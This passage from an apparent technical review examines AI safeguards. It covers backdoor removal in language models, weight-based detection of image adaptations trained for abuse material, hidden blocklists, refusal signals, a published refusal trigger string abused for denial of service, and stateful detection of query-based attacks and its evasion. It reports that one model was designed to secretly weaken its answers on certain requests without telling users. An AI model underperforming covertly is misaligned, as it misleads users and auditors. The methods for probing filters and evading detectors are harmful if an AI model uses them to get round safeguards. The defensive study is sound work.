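In these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger and could measure whether it still worked. A defender facing an unknown backdoor can't run that test. The dummy trigger may stop working while the real one still works, and the defender would see the same result as if both had stopped.

An auditor who disables an internal feature that identifies a trigger may still leave the backdoor working. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They found internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly, but switching many of these features off rarely stopped the change of language.

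The reverse can also happen, where a model still recognises a trigger but no longer acts on it. To tell these cases apart, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses models that announce when they recognise a trigger, before carrying out the planted task, although a real poisoner would not include this announcement.

Removing a backdoor also doesn't reveal whether the model had one, who planted it or whether anyone has used it. A defender can't confirm a suspected trigger on a model that no longer responds to it, so they should save an untouched copy before trying to clean the model.

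## Testing image models with random vectors instead of prompts

A defender who suspects a planted trigger can type in a candidate and see what the model produces, but this test can be a crime if the output is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that only law enforcement may generate CSAM to assess a model in the United States. This excludes AI developers and the hotlines that receive reports of abuse, although hotlines can legally hold such material. Developers therefore test harmless stand-ins or skip the test.

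The Crime and Policing Act 2026 created an exemption in England and Wales that lets the government authorise approved organisations to test whether a system can produce CSAM, but the scheme was not yet operating in November 2026 (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*). The United States has no equivalent.

These laws rule out every search that prompts a model and scores its answers. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs neither a prompt nor an output. The researchers work at MIT, Boston University and the child safety nonprofit Thorn. A second reason to avoid prompts is that the people who adapt a model may have disguised the words that produce the images (*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, 2026).

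### Low-rank adaptation

The test looks at adaptations, small files that change what an existing model produces. Most people make them with low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft for language models. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a model's weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

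W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is a small number that the person training the adaptation chooses. Suppose W₀ is a 3-by-3 matrix and *r* is 1. If B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (2, 0, 1), their product is:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The file stores six numbers instead of nine. The reduction is much greater for large matrices. A square matrix with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while two thin matrices of rank 4 together have 98,304. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices this way, which reduced the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

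People use adaptations of image models for harmless purposes such as imitating a style of painting. Mai and colleagues note that anyone can train one on a few images with consumer hardware and share the file separately from the base model. Offenders also train and share adaptations, which can make a general-purpose image model specialise in CSAM. The hosting platform Civitai has reported hundreds of thousands of new adaptations in a single month, far too many to review by hand even if testing them with prompts were legal.

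### How Gaussian probing works

The image models in the study are diffusion models. They start with random numbers and turn them into a picture over a series of steps, normally with a text prompt to steer the process. Gaussian probing uses the same kind of starting point but leaves out the prompt:

1. The auditor loads the base model with the adaptation and draws a vector of random numbers from a normal, or Gaussian, distribution.
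2. The model processes this vector over 30 steps. At each step, the software records the activity in a few chosen layers.
3. The auditor repeats this with more random vectors and averages the recordings.
4. A simple classifier, trained on adaptations whose purpose is known, sorts the average into one of three classes: ordinary, adult or CSAM.

For one layer, the average is

Φ(Δ) = (1/mT) × Σ Σ H_t(Δ, ν_j)

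Here Δ is the adaptation, ν_j is one of *m* random vectors, and H_t is the layer's response at step *t* of *T*. Suppose the layer's response has only two numbers, and the auditor uses two random vectors and two steps. If the four responses are (1, 4), (3, 2), (2, 5) and (2, 1), their average is (2, 3). If known harmless adaptations have averages near (2, 3) and prohibited ones near (5, 1), the classifier would label this adaptation harmless.

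The software never converts the numbers into a picture. "We never run the model all the way to the end," Suriyakumar told MIT News (Zewe, 2026, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*).

This method feeds random query vectors directly into the model and, unlike the searches in earlier sections, doesn't steer them towards a harmful output. Related methods adjust their probes to make the classes easier to separate. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against this because adjusted probes might generate CSAM, and adjusting them might legally count as intent to generate it. They also couldn't use an earlier image-free method because it needed sample images of whatever the auditor was looking for.

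Random input can still be informative because an adaptation changes the model's calculations even without a prompt. For a small adaptation, the change in a layer's response is roughly

H_t(Δ, ν) − H_t(0, ν) ≈ J_t Δ

where J_t measures how sensitive the response is to each weight. Changes to weights that hardly affect the calculation therefore hardly affect the result. A method that reads the weights directly may give those changes as much importance as any others.

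### What the classifier recognises

The researchers first tested the method on legal material, using three base models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev. The models range from 860 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers trained 1,000 adaptations on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult sexual content, varying the training settings at random. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on a compressed version of the raw weights.

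Both methods separated the two classes almost perfectly. The baseline did better on two of the three base models when the classifiers judged adaptations trained on datasets they hadn't seen. But it could also tell two sets of ordinary pictures apart, which suggests that it was partly recognising the datasets rather than their subject. Gaussian probing was close to guessing between the ordinary sets for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, as expected if it responds to the difference between ordinary and adult content. For SDXL, it responded partly to the dataset and partly to the subject.

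In a set of more than 1,000 SDXL adaptations from Civitai, the size of the weight changes was another shortcut for classifiers. Adult adaptations tended to have a higher rank and change the weights more. A classifier given only the size of the change in each layer did about as well as the baseline. When the researchers rescaled the test adaptations so that every layer's change had the same size, the baseline's ROC-AUC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

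### The 100% result

The main test used about 1,000 ordinary and adult adaptations from Civitai. The researchers took the ordinary ones from the site's family-friendly version and checked their names, descriptions and sample pictures for signs of adult content. They found the adult ones by keyword and required each to have at least one sample picture that a classifier rated as explicit.

Authorised organisations gave the researchers access to 126 adaptations made for CSAM, but the researchers never possessed the files. To avoid helping people find them, the paper doesn't disclose how they were obtained or verified, so outsiders can't check the labels.

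| Base model | Random vectors | CSAM adaptations detected | Ordinary adaptations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 512 | 18 of 18 | under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 512 | 34 of 34 | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 4 | 74 of 74 | 4.2% |

Zewe describes this as 100% accuracy in identifying adaptations made for CSAM, but the figure is recall, since the method also raised false alarms. The baseline did much worse, with ROC-AUCs of 0.68 to 0.87 on tasks that involved CSAM adaptations. It took thousands of numbers as input and had few training examples.

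The samples are so small that, even if they were representative, the true share of missed adaptations could be as high as 15% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 8% for SDXL and 4% for FLUX. The researchers used only four random vectors on FLUX because of limits on computing and security. An average of four varies about 11 times as much as an average of 512, so the method's detection of all 74 FLUX adaptations is encouraging.

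The CSAM adaptations also came from different sources than the others, so the classifier may have learned some difference between the sources. Differences between sources mattered in a later experiment that used another method and harmless pictures. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise adaptations made from bird photographs. Its ROC-AUC was 0.957 when the training examples included both of their bird collections, but 0.77 or 0.85 when the test birds came from a collection it hadn't seen. Suriyakumar and colleagues present their result as evidence that the classes are separable in their data, not as a claim of near-perfect detection on a real platform.

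As with Microsoft's scanner, even a low false alarm rate could produce far more false alarms than real cases on a large platform. But here a reviewer can't legally test a flagged adaptation by running it, so they would have to rely on other evidence, such as the uploader's description, or refer the file to the police.

The method flagged about 2% to 4% of the adult adaptations. Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct, because the researchers suspect that some of the flagged adaptations had CSAM in their training data.

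### Reading an adaptation without running it

Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use only the weights. They apply singular value decomposition, which one entrant in Jane Street's contest used to find the Game of Life trigger. That entrant examined the input direction *v*, while Africa and colleagues use the output direction *u*.

In the 3-by-3 example above, *v* points along A, (2, 0, 1), and *u* points along B, (1, 2, 0). If someone trains an adaptation to produce the same subject in response to a different word, *v* may change, but *u* should stay much the same because the adaptation still has to add that subject to the picture. Real adaptations are more complicated, but in tests *u* also indicated the subject better than *v* did.

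The researchers used only harmless adaptations, with the apparent age of people in synthetic portraits standing in for the prohibited subject. The method separated three age groups with a ROC-AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. On a broader set of 957 adaptations, which also covered subjects such as birds and textures, Gaussian probing did slightly better, scoring 0.986 compared with 0.976. Combining the two raised the score to as much as 0.995, so each detects something the other misses.

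The researchers also trained 60 adaptations to produce a particular age group only after a planted trigger, and 60 to do so without needing a trigger. The ROC-AUC was 0.83 for those with a trigger and 1.00 for those without. Guessing would score 0.5; the paper gives the chance level as 0.33, but that is the chance of naming the right group out of three. An auditor can therefore learn something about what a trigger activates without finding the trigger. This doesn't establish that the method would recognise CSAM, which combines features that the researchers tested only separately or not at all.

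### What the auditor doesn't learn

Neither method reveals which words produce the prohibited images. A platform can still remove a flagged file, but it can't use the result to add terms to a blocklist.

The file sometimes names the trigger keyword. Africa and colleagues examined 63,288 image adaptations from a large hosting platform. One training program, used for 45% of them, records a single trigger keyword. Another, used for 21%, records much more, including how often each trigger keyword appeared in the training captions. But uploaders can edit these records, and a listed keyword doesn't show what the adaptation produces.

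Both methods also require white-box access, so an outsider can't use them on a commercial image service. Even possessing a model file may be a legal risk, because the 2026 Act in England and Wales makes it an offence to possess an image generator made to produce CSAM.

That offence depends on what the maker intended. Gaussian probing gives evidence of what an adaptation was trained on, which could help show intent but doesn't prove it. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions in either country that would indicate how much technical evidence a court would want.

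### Base models and evasion

A model can also have a harmful capability that nobody trained it for. Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blond people and separate pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then generate pictures of blond people wearing glasses, although no training picture showed both. A base model might combine concepts in the same way to produce prohibited images, and a test for specialised adaptations wouldn't detect this ability.

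Suriyakumar and colleagues haven't tested unadapted base models, though they plan to. One difficulty is the lack of labelled examples. A classifier can learn from hundreds of adaptations of one base model, but there are far fewer base models to compare. The study also leaves out merged models and capabilities that arise when a user combines several adaptations.

The study tested only one form of evasion, rescaling, and the researchers call for work on others. They ask anyone who finds a weakness to report it privately and publish only after everyone using the method has received a fix. Africa and colleagues found that their own method withstood rescaling, added noise and lower numerical precision. They also found two moderately effective evasion techniques but withheld the details.

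Private reporting works for ordinary software because the company usually wants to fix the fault. Mai and colleagues point out that some of the services involved profit from the abuse, so a warning would help them avoid detection. There is also no central body to receive such reports and decide who should see them.

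## Keeping blocked terms out of reach

Copilot and Stable Diffusion came with encoded copies of their blocklists, and researchers decoded both. Operators can reveal much less. Each way of revealing less makes some searches harder, but most also make the tool harder to use or audit.

### Keeping the list on a server

If the list of blocked terms stays on a server, as WeChat's did, attackers have to test every guess through the product, where the operator can limit how fast they send queries, charge for each one or watch for suspicious ones.

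Keeping the blocked terms on a server takes little extra work when the tool already runs on one. Copilot sent code to remote computers to get its suggestions, so GitHub could have checked the words there. The defence doesn't suit a model like Stable Diffusion, which people can run on their own computers. The software would have to send every image to the developers for checking, and a user could delete the line of code that sends them.

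### Encoding the list with a secret key

An operator can also mix a secret number, the key, into the calculation that encodes each word. The small hash function that illustrated Copilot's list always started at 5 and turned *cat* into 05. Suppose the operator follows the same steps but starts from a secret number, say 48:

- c: 48 × 33 + 3 = 1,587, which leaves 87
- a: 87 × 33 + 1 = 2,872, which leaves 72
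- t: 72 × 33 + 20 = 2,396, which leaves 96

Someone who steals this list finds only the entry 96. *Dog* also gives 96 if the starting number is 74, and every other three-letter word gives 96 for exactly one of the hundred possible starting numbers, so the entry alone doesn't reveal which word was blocked. A thief with several entries could try all hundred starting numbers and see which one turned every entry into a plausible word, but a real 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values.

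The key doesn't stop someone who can use the product from finding blocked terms. When they type *cat*, the server encodes it with the correct key, finds the result, 96, on the list and blocks the message. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 most common words are on the list, and each triggers the filter by itself. Group testing, with a few hundred words in each message, would find them in about 220 messages, which takes just under two hours at one message every 30 seconds.

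The key has to stay on the server too, because a program that checks words on the user's computer needs the key, and anyone with the program can extract it. A keyed list therefore mainly protects against a leak of the list without the key. The operator also loses flexible matching, because a well-designed keyed code for one spelling is unrelated to the code for another, so every variant has to be stored separately.

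### Giving the same response to every block

A block's form can reveal which part of the system caused it. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* listed three forms in Claude models. A classifier that stopped a reply set a special marker, a failed check on the input produced an error code, and the model's own refusals arrived as ordinary text. Anthropic planned to use the marker for all three. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* repeated the plan and warned developers that a stopped reply came with no explanation.

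According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier refusal now usually comes with one of five labels, such as biology or cybersecurity, which could help a searcher somewhat. With only yes-or-no results, finding one word among 10,000 takes at least 14 queries in the worst case. With seven possible results (an answer, five labels, or a refusal without a label), five queries could be enough in theory. Real words don't divide evenly among the labels, so the actual saving would be much smaller.

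Uniform responses wouldn't stop a search like the one on WeChat, which relied only on whether a message got through. They would, however, hide the cause of a block, so a searcher couldn't tell a fixed list from a model that might answer on the next attempt. Developers would lose the same information, which they can get from Anthropic's labels and use to decide whether to rewrite a refused request or send it to another model.

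Anthropic also makes probing more expensive by charging for some refusals that arrive before any output. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It applies only to three categories in which Anthropic has measured few false alarms, so it should seldom fall on harmless requests.

### Removing scores and debug messages

Without scores, a searcher can't see that a word has brought a prompt closer to being blocked. If the limit is 0.50, a sensitive word could push a harmless sentence that scores 0.45 over it, but the searcher would need extra queries to find such a sentence.

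Removing scores therefore slows a search without preventing it. It also makes mistaken blocks harder to fix, because a customer who can't see whether a harmless message scored 0.51 or 0.95 can't tell whether a slightly higher limit would let it through. Detailed error messages involve the same tradeoff. An operator can keep them in its own logs, but then customers need its help to diagnose a block.

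### Changing the list

A recovered list goes out of date if the operator keeps changing it. If an operator replaced 5% of the entries every month, 54% of a recovered list would still be valid after a year. But an operator can't stop blocking a dangerous term just because outsiders have found it. Frequent changes also force auditors to repeat their tests and make the tool less predictable for users.

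Operators can also change a classifier, usually by retraining it. After someone reported a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The method had given access only to routine defensive security work, so the new classifier probably blocked more harmless requests.

### From words to meanings

None of these defences fixes the main weakness of a word list, which is that people can express the same idea in other words. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) measured this weakness for image generators. A language model wrote prompts about harmful concepts and a harmless counterpart for each. On concepts reserved for testing, a word list sorted 89.5% of prompts correctly when the harmful ones contained the listed word, but 48.2% when they used a synonym. Half the prompts were harmless,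 so guessing would have scored 50%.

Latent Guard checks prompts against a list of blocked concepts by comparing meanings instead of matching words. The image generator already computes an embedding of each prompt, and a small added network picks out the parts that relate to a given concept, such as the last word of "a man gets murdered" for the concept of murder. Liu and colleagues trained this network to place the murder prompt close to its concept and a harmless version, "a man gets kissed", far from it. The filter blocks a prompt if its cosine similarity to any listed concept is above a threshold.

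Latent Guard correctly classified 86.7% of the prompts with listed words and 82.4% of those with synonyms. With 578 concepts, the check added about a millisecond per prompt and needed 13 megabytes of memory. A language model with 7 billion parameters took 0.383 seconds per prompt and classified about 75% of the prompts in each set correctly. Latent Guard still needed a good list. When the researchers removed half of the concepts, its accuracy on a separate collection of prompts fell from 79% to 60%.

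*Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) filters finished images by their meaning. Stable Diffusion's filter had compared each image only with forbidden concepts. Espresso pairs each forbidden concept with an acceptable one, such as "violence" with "peaceful", and blocks the image if it is closer to the forbidden one. It would block an image with a similarity of 0.21 to "violence" if the image's similarity to "peaceful" were 0.19, but not if it were 0.23.

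Espresso missed 20% of violent images, compared with 90% for an earlier classifier, and 14% of images with nudity, compared with 39%. It still missed 53% of disturbing images. The wording of the forbidden concept also affected how well it preserved ordinary pictures. Espresso scored only 0.37 out of 1 when the concept was the cartoon fish Nemo, which the researchers blamed on the name's ambiguity, since Nemo is also a fictional ship's captain. With the entry changed to "Nemo fish", the score was 0.97 on a different set of pictures.

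### What the newer classifiers cost

AI companies now use trained classifiers to check conversations with their chatbots. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's system, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses two stages to save computing. A simple classifier called a linear probe screens every exchange using the model's internal activity, and a stronger check examines the suspicious ones. If the probe uses 1 unit of computing per exchange, the stronger check uses 25, and the probe flags 5% of exchanges for it, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.25 units, instead of 25 for giving every exchange the stronger check. A false alarm in the first stage wastes some computing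 but doesn't necessarily cause a refusal. Of the four systems that Anthropic compared, the production version with this design was the most robust and efficient.

OpenAI divides the work similarly. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers find relevant content and a reasoning model reviews it. In some launches, this reasoning used up to 16% of total compute, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. The company also released models that apply a written policy without special training for it. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that these models can be slow, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may still be more accurate.

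Average rates of false alarms can hide large differences between users. According to Anthropic's early figure, Fable 5's classifier sent requests to another model in fewer than 5% of sessions. Tech Jack Solutions reported this figure but noted that it means little to someone whose work often triggers the classifier. The figure also includes requests that Anthropic meant to block, so it isn't a false alarm rate. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said the newer model's safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but would still block some harmless requests out of caution.

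A trained classifier doesn't need a list of words that someone could steal and decode, but people can still probe it by sending varied inputs and recording which ones it blocks.

### What four image editors block

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested image editors from Alibaba, Google and OpenAI. They could separate a model's own refusals from the blocks of a filter around it only for Alibaba's Qwen editor, because its underlying model was public. They tested that editor both through the company's service and on their own computers.

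They paired 660 images, half of them unsafe, with nine editing instructions. Some instructions were neutral, such as improving the brightness, some asked the editor to hide sensitive content, and others asked for something harmful. Running all 5,940 pairs on four systems took 23,760 runs and cost about $560. The table shows the percentage of requests that each system blocked:

| Request | Gemini | GPT | Qwen service | Qwen run locally |
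|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, any image | 87.1 | 81.6 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Neutral instruction, unsafe image | 24.2 | 22.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Benign request | 14.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0 |

Benign requests were neutral edits to safe images and requests to hide sensitive content in any image. Many of the safe images showed subjects close to risky ones. On 200 ordinary photographs, Gemini blocked 3.6% of benign requests and GPT blocked 0.7%.

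The local Qwen model never refused, while the service blocked 6.8% of all requests. If the service runs the same model, a filter around it did all of the blocking. The service returned no refusal message, only the error code 404, which normally means that something is missing. When the researchers repeated failed requests, some errors persisted, which suggested a deliberate block. An ordinary customer could easily mistake such an error for a technical fault.

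In Yang and colleagues' tests, the Qwen service seemed to block requests because of their images, although they suggest that it uses basic text filtering. The service blocked 11% to 12% of requests with unsafe images and about 2% of those with safe ones, and the instruction made little difference. It blocked 62% of requests with sexual images labelled unsafe.

They also found a possible trigger keyword in OpenAI's editor. The editor refused every request with one harmful instruction but allowed a third of those with another, although a separate classifier gave both instructions the same risk score. The researchers suspect that a particular word in the first instruction triggered the refusals. But the two instructions also asked for different things, so the editor may have reacted to the meaning instead. A better test would replace the suspected word while keeping the request the same.

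### Identifying a hidden embedding model

An operator that compares meanings may also hide which embedding model it uses. This could hinder a searcher, since Rando and colleagues needed the exact version of CLIP to decode Stable Diffusion's list. In *The TellTail of Embeddings*, Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) tested how well an embedding model stays hidden in a retrieval system. Such a system finds the passages most similar to a question and either shows them or gives them to a language model to write an answer.

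Embedding models can rank the same passages differently. If a system answers a question about George Washington with passages A, B and C in that order, a searcher can run the same question through candidate models. If only one of them also ranks the passages A, B, C, it is probably the one the system uses. When the system didn't show the order, questions on a single topic were more useful for identifying the model, because they retrieved many similar passages that the models ranked differently.

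If the system shows only a written answer, the searcher can craft questions for each candidate model to find out which one the system uses. To make one particular model retrieve passages about Harry Potter, Garra and colleagues added text to a question on another subject. On average, 90 of that model's top 100 passages were about Harry Potter, compared with about 4 for other models, so an answer about Harry Potter revealed that the system used that model.

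They tested 53 embedding models, but the searcher had only 19 of them as candidates and had to answer "unknown" for the rest:

| What the searcher sees | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Full ranking of passages | 100% |
| Top three passages, in no order | 94.3% |
| Written answer only | 92.5% |
| Written answer from OpenWebUI, a popular application | 83.0% |

These rates are inflated because 34 of the 53 models were not among the candidates, so someone who always answered "unknown" would have been right 64% of the time. The method still correctly identified 16 of the 19 candidates in the OpenWebUI test, where the application also rewrote the searcher's questions. Each test with written answers used 190 questions.

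Garra and colleagues conclude that hiding the embedding model provides little protection. They didn't test content filters, which may return only "allowed" or "blocked" and so reveal much less per query. A searcher who identified a filter's embedding model would still have to find the blocked concepts, but could use the model to make better guesses.

### A trigger that Anthropic published

Anthropic published a trigger keyword in its September 2025 documentation so that developers could test how their products handled a refusal without writing a harmful prompt. The keyword was a long string that made Claude's classifiers stop a reply. It worked much like the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs detect as if it were a virus so that people can test the programs.

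The string worked wherever Claude read it, unlike a setting in a developer's account. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, warned that anyone could stop a product that used Claude by putting the string in a web page, support ticket or shared chat. If the product kept the string in the conversation history, every later request would fail. The string could also reveal that a product ran on Claude.

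In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr described adding the string to every page of a blog to keep Claude away. When a reader complained that publishing the trick would lead someone to defeat it, Aphyr replied that the string was in Anthropic's own documentation.

*The Refusal String Attack* (2026) describes an automated agent that stopped after reading the string. Its sessions ended without an error message, so the failure looked like a timeout or a bug. The logs showed policy violations, so its operators first removed a task involving Wikipedia. That didn't help, and they spent another twelve hours looking for the cause. A more informative response would have saved them much of that work.

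By May 2026 the string had disappeared from the documentation, and Frichette reports that it no longer works. It caused trouble mainly because any text Claude read could set it off, and less because it was public. A test setting in the developer's request would have served the same purpose without giving outsiders a way to stop the product.

### Secrecy and publication

An operator can keep secret what its filter looks for, or whether the filter has acted on a particular request. Anthropic tried the second with Fable 5, whose system card said the model would detect requests about developing advanced language models and limit its own effectiveness without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison described a huge outcry. In June 2026 the company apologised and made these interventions visible, openly sending flagged requests to an older model.

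Anthropic (2026) said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so it would have to accept more false alarms while it improved the classifiers. Some users would therefore lose answers they might otherwise have received. But users who can see a block can report a mistake or try another tool. Someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may rely on it, and an auditor may mistake it for the best the model can do. Willison welcomed the change to visible safeguards but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

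Hiding what a filter looks for is most justified when the filter is an exact word list like Copilot's. Publishing the subjects covered by a classifier that judges meaning is less risky, because changing one word may not be enough to get past it. Publishing those subjects and the false alarm rates would tell most users what to expect. Operators could keep the list and the scores out of public responses but share them under a confidentiality agreement with auditors who need to check individual decisions.

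## Detecting a systematic search from its queries

To work out what is on a hidden blocklist, a searcher has to send queries, and the operator can see all of them. One fragment from the halving search on WeChat might look like a typing mistake, but sixteen fragments of the same sentence in a row look like a test. Operators can therefore detect a search by comparing queries, or make it harder by limiting what each account can send.

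### How stateful detection works

Most filters are stateless, which means they check each query by itself. A stateful detector also keeps a record of earlier queries. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), it typically has a way to turn queries into features, a store of past queries and a threshold for how similar two queries may be.

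Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed one for image classifiers. They wanted to stop people who alter a picture slightly, send it, look at the result and repeat this until the classifier mislabels the picture. Their detector turns each picture into an embedding of 256 numbers and stores it under the sender's account. For each new query *q*, it finds the *k* closest earlier queries from that account and averages their distances:

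d(q) = (1/k) × Σ ‖E(q) − E(q_i)‖

E(q) is the embedding of the new query, and E(q_i) is the embedding of an earlier query. The detector flags the new query if d(q) is below the threshold.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, *k* is 2 and the threshold is 2. One account has sent queries at (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and now sends one at (2, 2). Its two nearest neighbours are each 1 away, so the average is 1 and the detector flags it. Another account has sent queries at (0, 0), (6, 8) and (15, 4), and now sends one at (3, 4). The two nearest are each 5 away, so the average is 5 and the query passes.

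Chen and colleagues trained the embedding model to place altered versions of a picture close together. A detector that compared raw pixels would miss many brightened or darkened versions. In one test with such pictures, the embeddings raised the average number of detections per attack from 60 to 481.

### Detection rates for image classifiers

Chen and colleagues set *k* to 50 and assumed that the operator would close an account after each detection, so the number of detections shows how many accounts an attacker would need. One standard attack took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, or one every 51 queries. This is close to the fastest possible rate, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The researchers' most effective disguise reduced the number of detections to 97.

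An attacker with only one account could avoid detection by waiting for old queries to expire. If the operator kept queries for 100 hours, avoiding 97 detections this way would take more than a year. Storing the queries would cost the operator at most $0.14 per user per month.

*PRADA* (2018) describes an earlier method for detecting people who copy a model by training another one on its answers. For each new picture, the detector measures the distance to the closest earlier picture in the same class. An ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a normal distribution. Someone copying a model often generates pictures at regular distances from one another, which produces spikes in the distribution. Once it has more than 100 distances, the detector tests how well they fit a normal distribution and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

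On a model that read handwritten digits, the PRADA detector caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries. It caught a third only after 5,560 queries, because that attack began with 5,000 random pictures that PRADA classified as normal. On a road-sign model, the threshold that caught every attack also caused many false alarms when a simulated car approaching a sign sent a series of pictures of it.

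*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses hashes instead of embeddings. Copilot's filter had one hash for each blocked word, but Blacklight hashes many pieces of a picture and keeps a small set of the results as a fingerprint. A slight change to the picture alters only some of the hashes, so near-copies still share most of them. Looking up a fingerprint takes almost the same time however many the operator has stored, so it is practical to compare a query with queries from all accounts, not just one.

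Blacklight detected four of the five attack methods after two to six queries and flagged more than 90% of the queries from those four. The 2019 detector flagged under 2% of the same queries because it clears its record after each detection and then needs 50 more queries before it can flag another, so it can flag at most one query in 51.

Closing an account is enough if attackers can't easily replace it, but otherwise they can continue from a new one. In Li and colleagues' tests, attackers who switched accounts still succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the 2019 detector, but never against Blacklight, which rejected every query it flagged.

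### Evasion and the move to text

Later researchers found ways around these detectors, including Blacklight. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes this to comparing a new query with one earlier query at a time, which can also cause false alarms when harmless queries are similar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives stills from a security camera as an example of such harmless queries. To counter the evasions, it proposes improving the measure of similarity and also tracking how the classifier's scores change over a series of queries.

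According to *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026), detection is harder for chatbots because people can reword a query freely, harmless users also send similar requests, and an attacker can use many accounts. PRADA did very badly on text. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) found that it raised alarms on 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers.

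Their own detector judges a whole batch of queries, which may come from one account or many. It compares the batch's embeddings with those of past traffic that the operator believes to be harmless, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here *x* and *x′* are past queries, *y* and *y′* are new ones, and *k* is a similarity score that approaches 0 as two embeddings move apart. Suppose past queries have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another. If a new batch is much like the past queries, all three averages are 0.30 and the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. If the new queries are mostly about one subject, their average similarity might be 0.60 to one another and 0.25 to past queries. The result is then 0.30 + 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.40, and the detector flags the batch if this exceeds the threshold.

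With batches of 1,500 queries, the detector flagged 0.3% of ordinary batches and every batch that came entirely from someone copying a model. When the copier's queries were mixed with ordinary ones, it caught 93.7% of batches in which they made up 10% of the queries, but only 59% when they made up 5%. The detector also relies on records of harmless past traffic. When 5% of that traffic actually came from copiers, it flagged 62.7% of ordinary batches.

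In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the operator can't tell which account sent a request. Their detector keeps one memory for all traffic and looks for requests that seem harmless on their own but serve the same harmful purpose. One embedding model places such requests close together even if their subjects differ. A second model helps avoid flagging people who merely ask about the same topic. TwinGate detected more than 76% of the harmful purposes, with a false alarm rate below 0.2%.

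These designs would probably catch some keyword searches much more easily than others. A halving search sends piece after piece of the same text, so its queries are very similar. A dictionary search sends unrelated words, so a detector that looks for similar queries might find none. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. Their image classifier mislabelled 8% of ordinary pictures, so anyone who wanted just one mistake could expect to find it after about 13 unrelated pictures. People looking for ordinary questions that a chatbot answers badly can also search with unrelated queries, although they usually need many more.

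### Anthropic's report on large-scale copying

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies wanted Claude's abilities, not its trigger keywords, but the operator faces a similar problem because each prompt may look harmless by itself.

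Accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so a detector that examined them separately could easily have missed the pattern. Anthropic also looked for links between accounts and found that those it attributed to DeepSeek had identical patterns of use, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. It used IP addresses and other technical data to trace the campaigns to particular companies, and in some cases other firms had seen the same activity on their own services.

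Some of the traffic came through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. The same kind of mixing weakened Liu, Guo and Dong's detector.

Anthropic said it had built classifiers to recognise copying and tools to find coordinated accounts, and that it was sharing technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers. It was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a copy without making them worse for legitimate customers. The report doesn't give the number of innocent accounts these systems flag.

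### Why most alerts can be false

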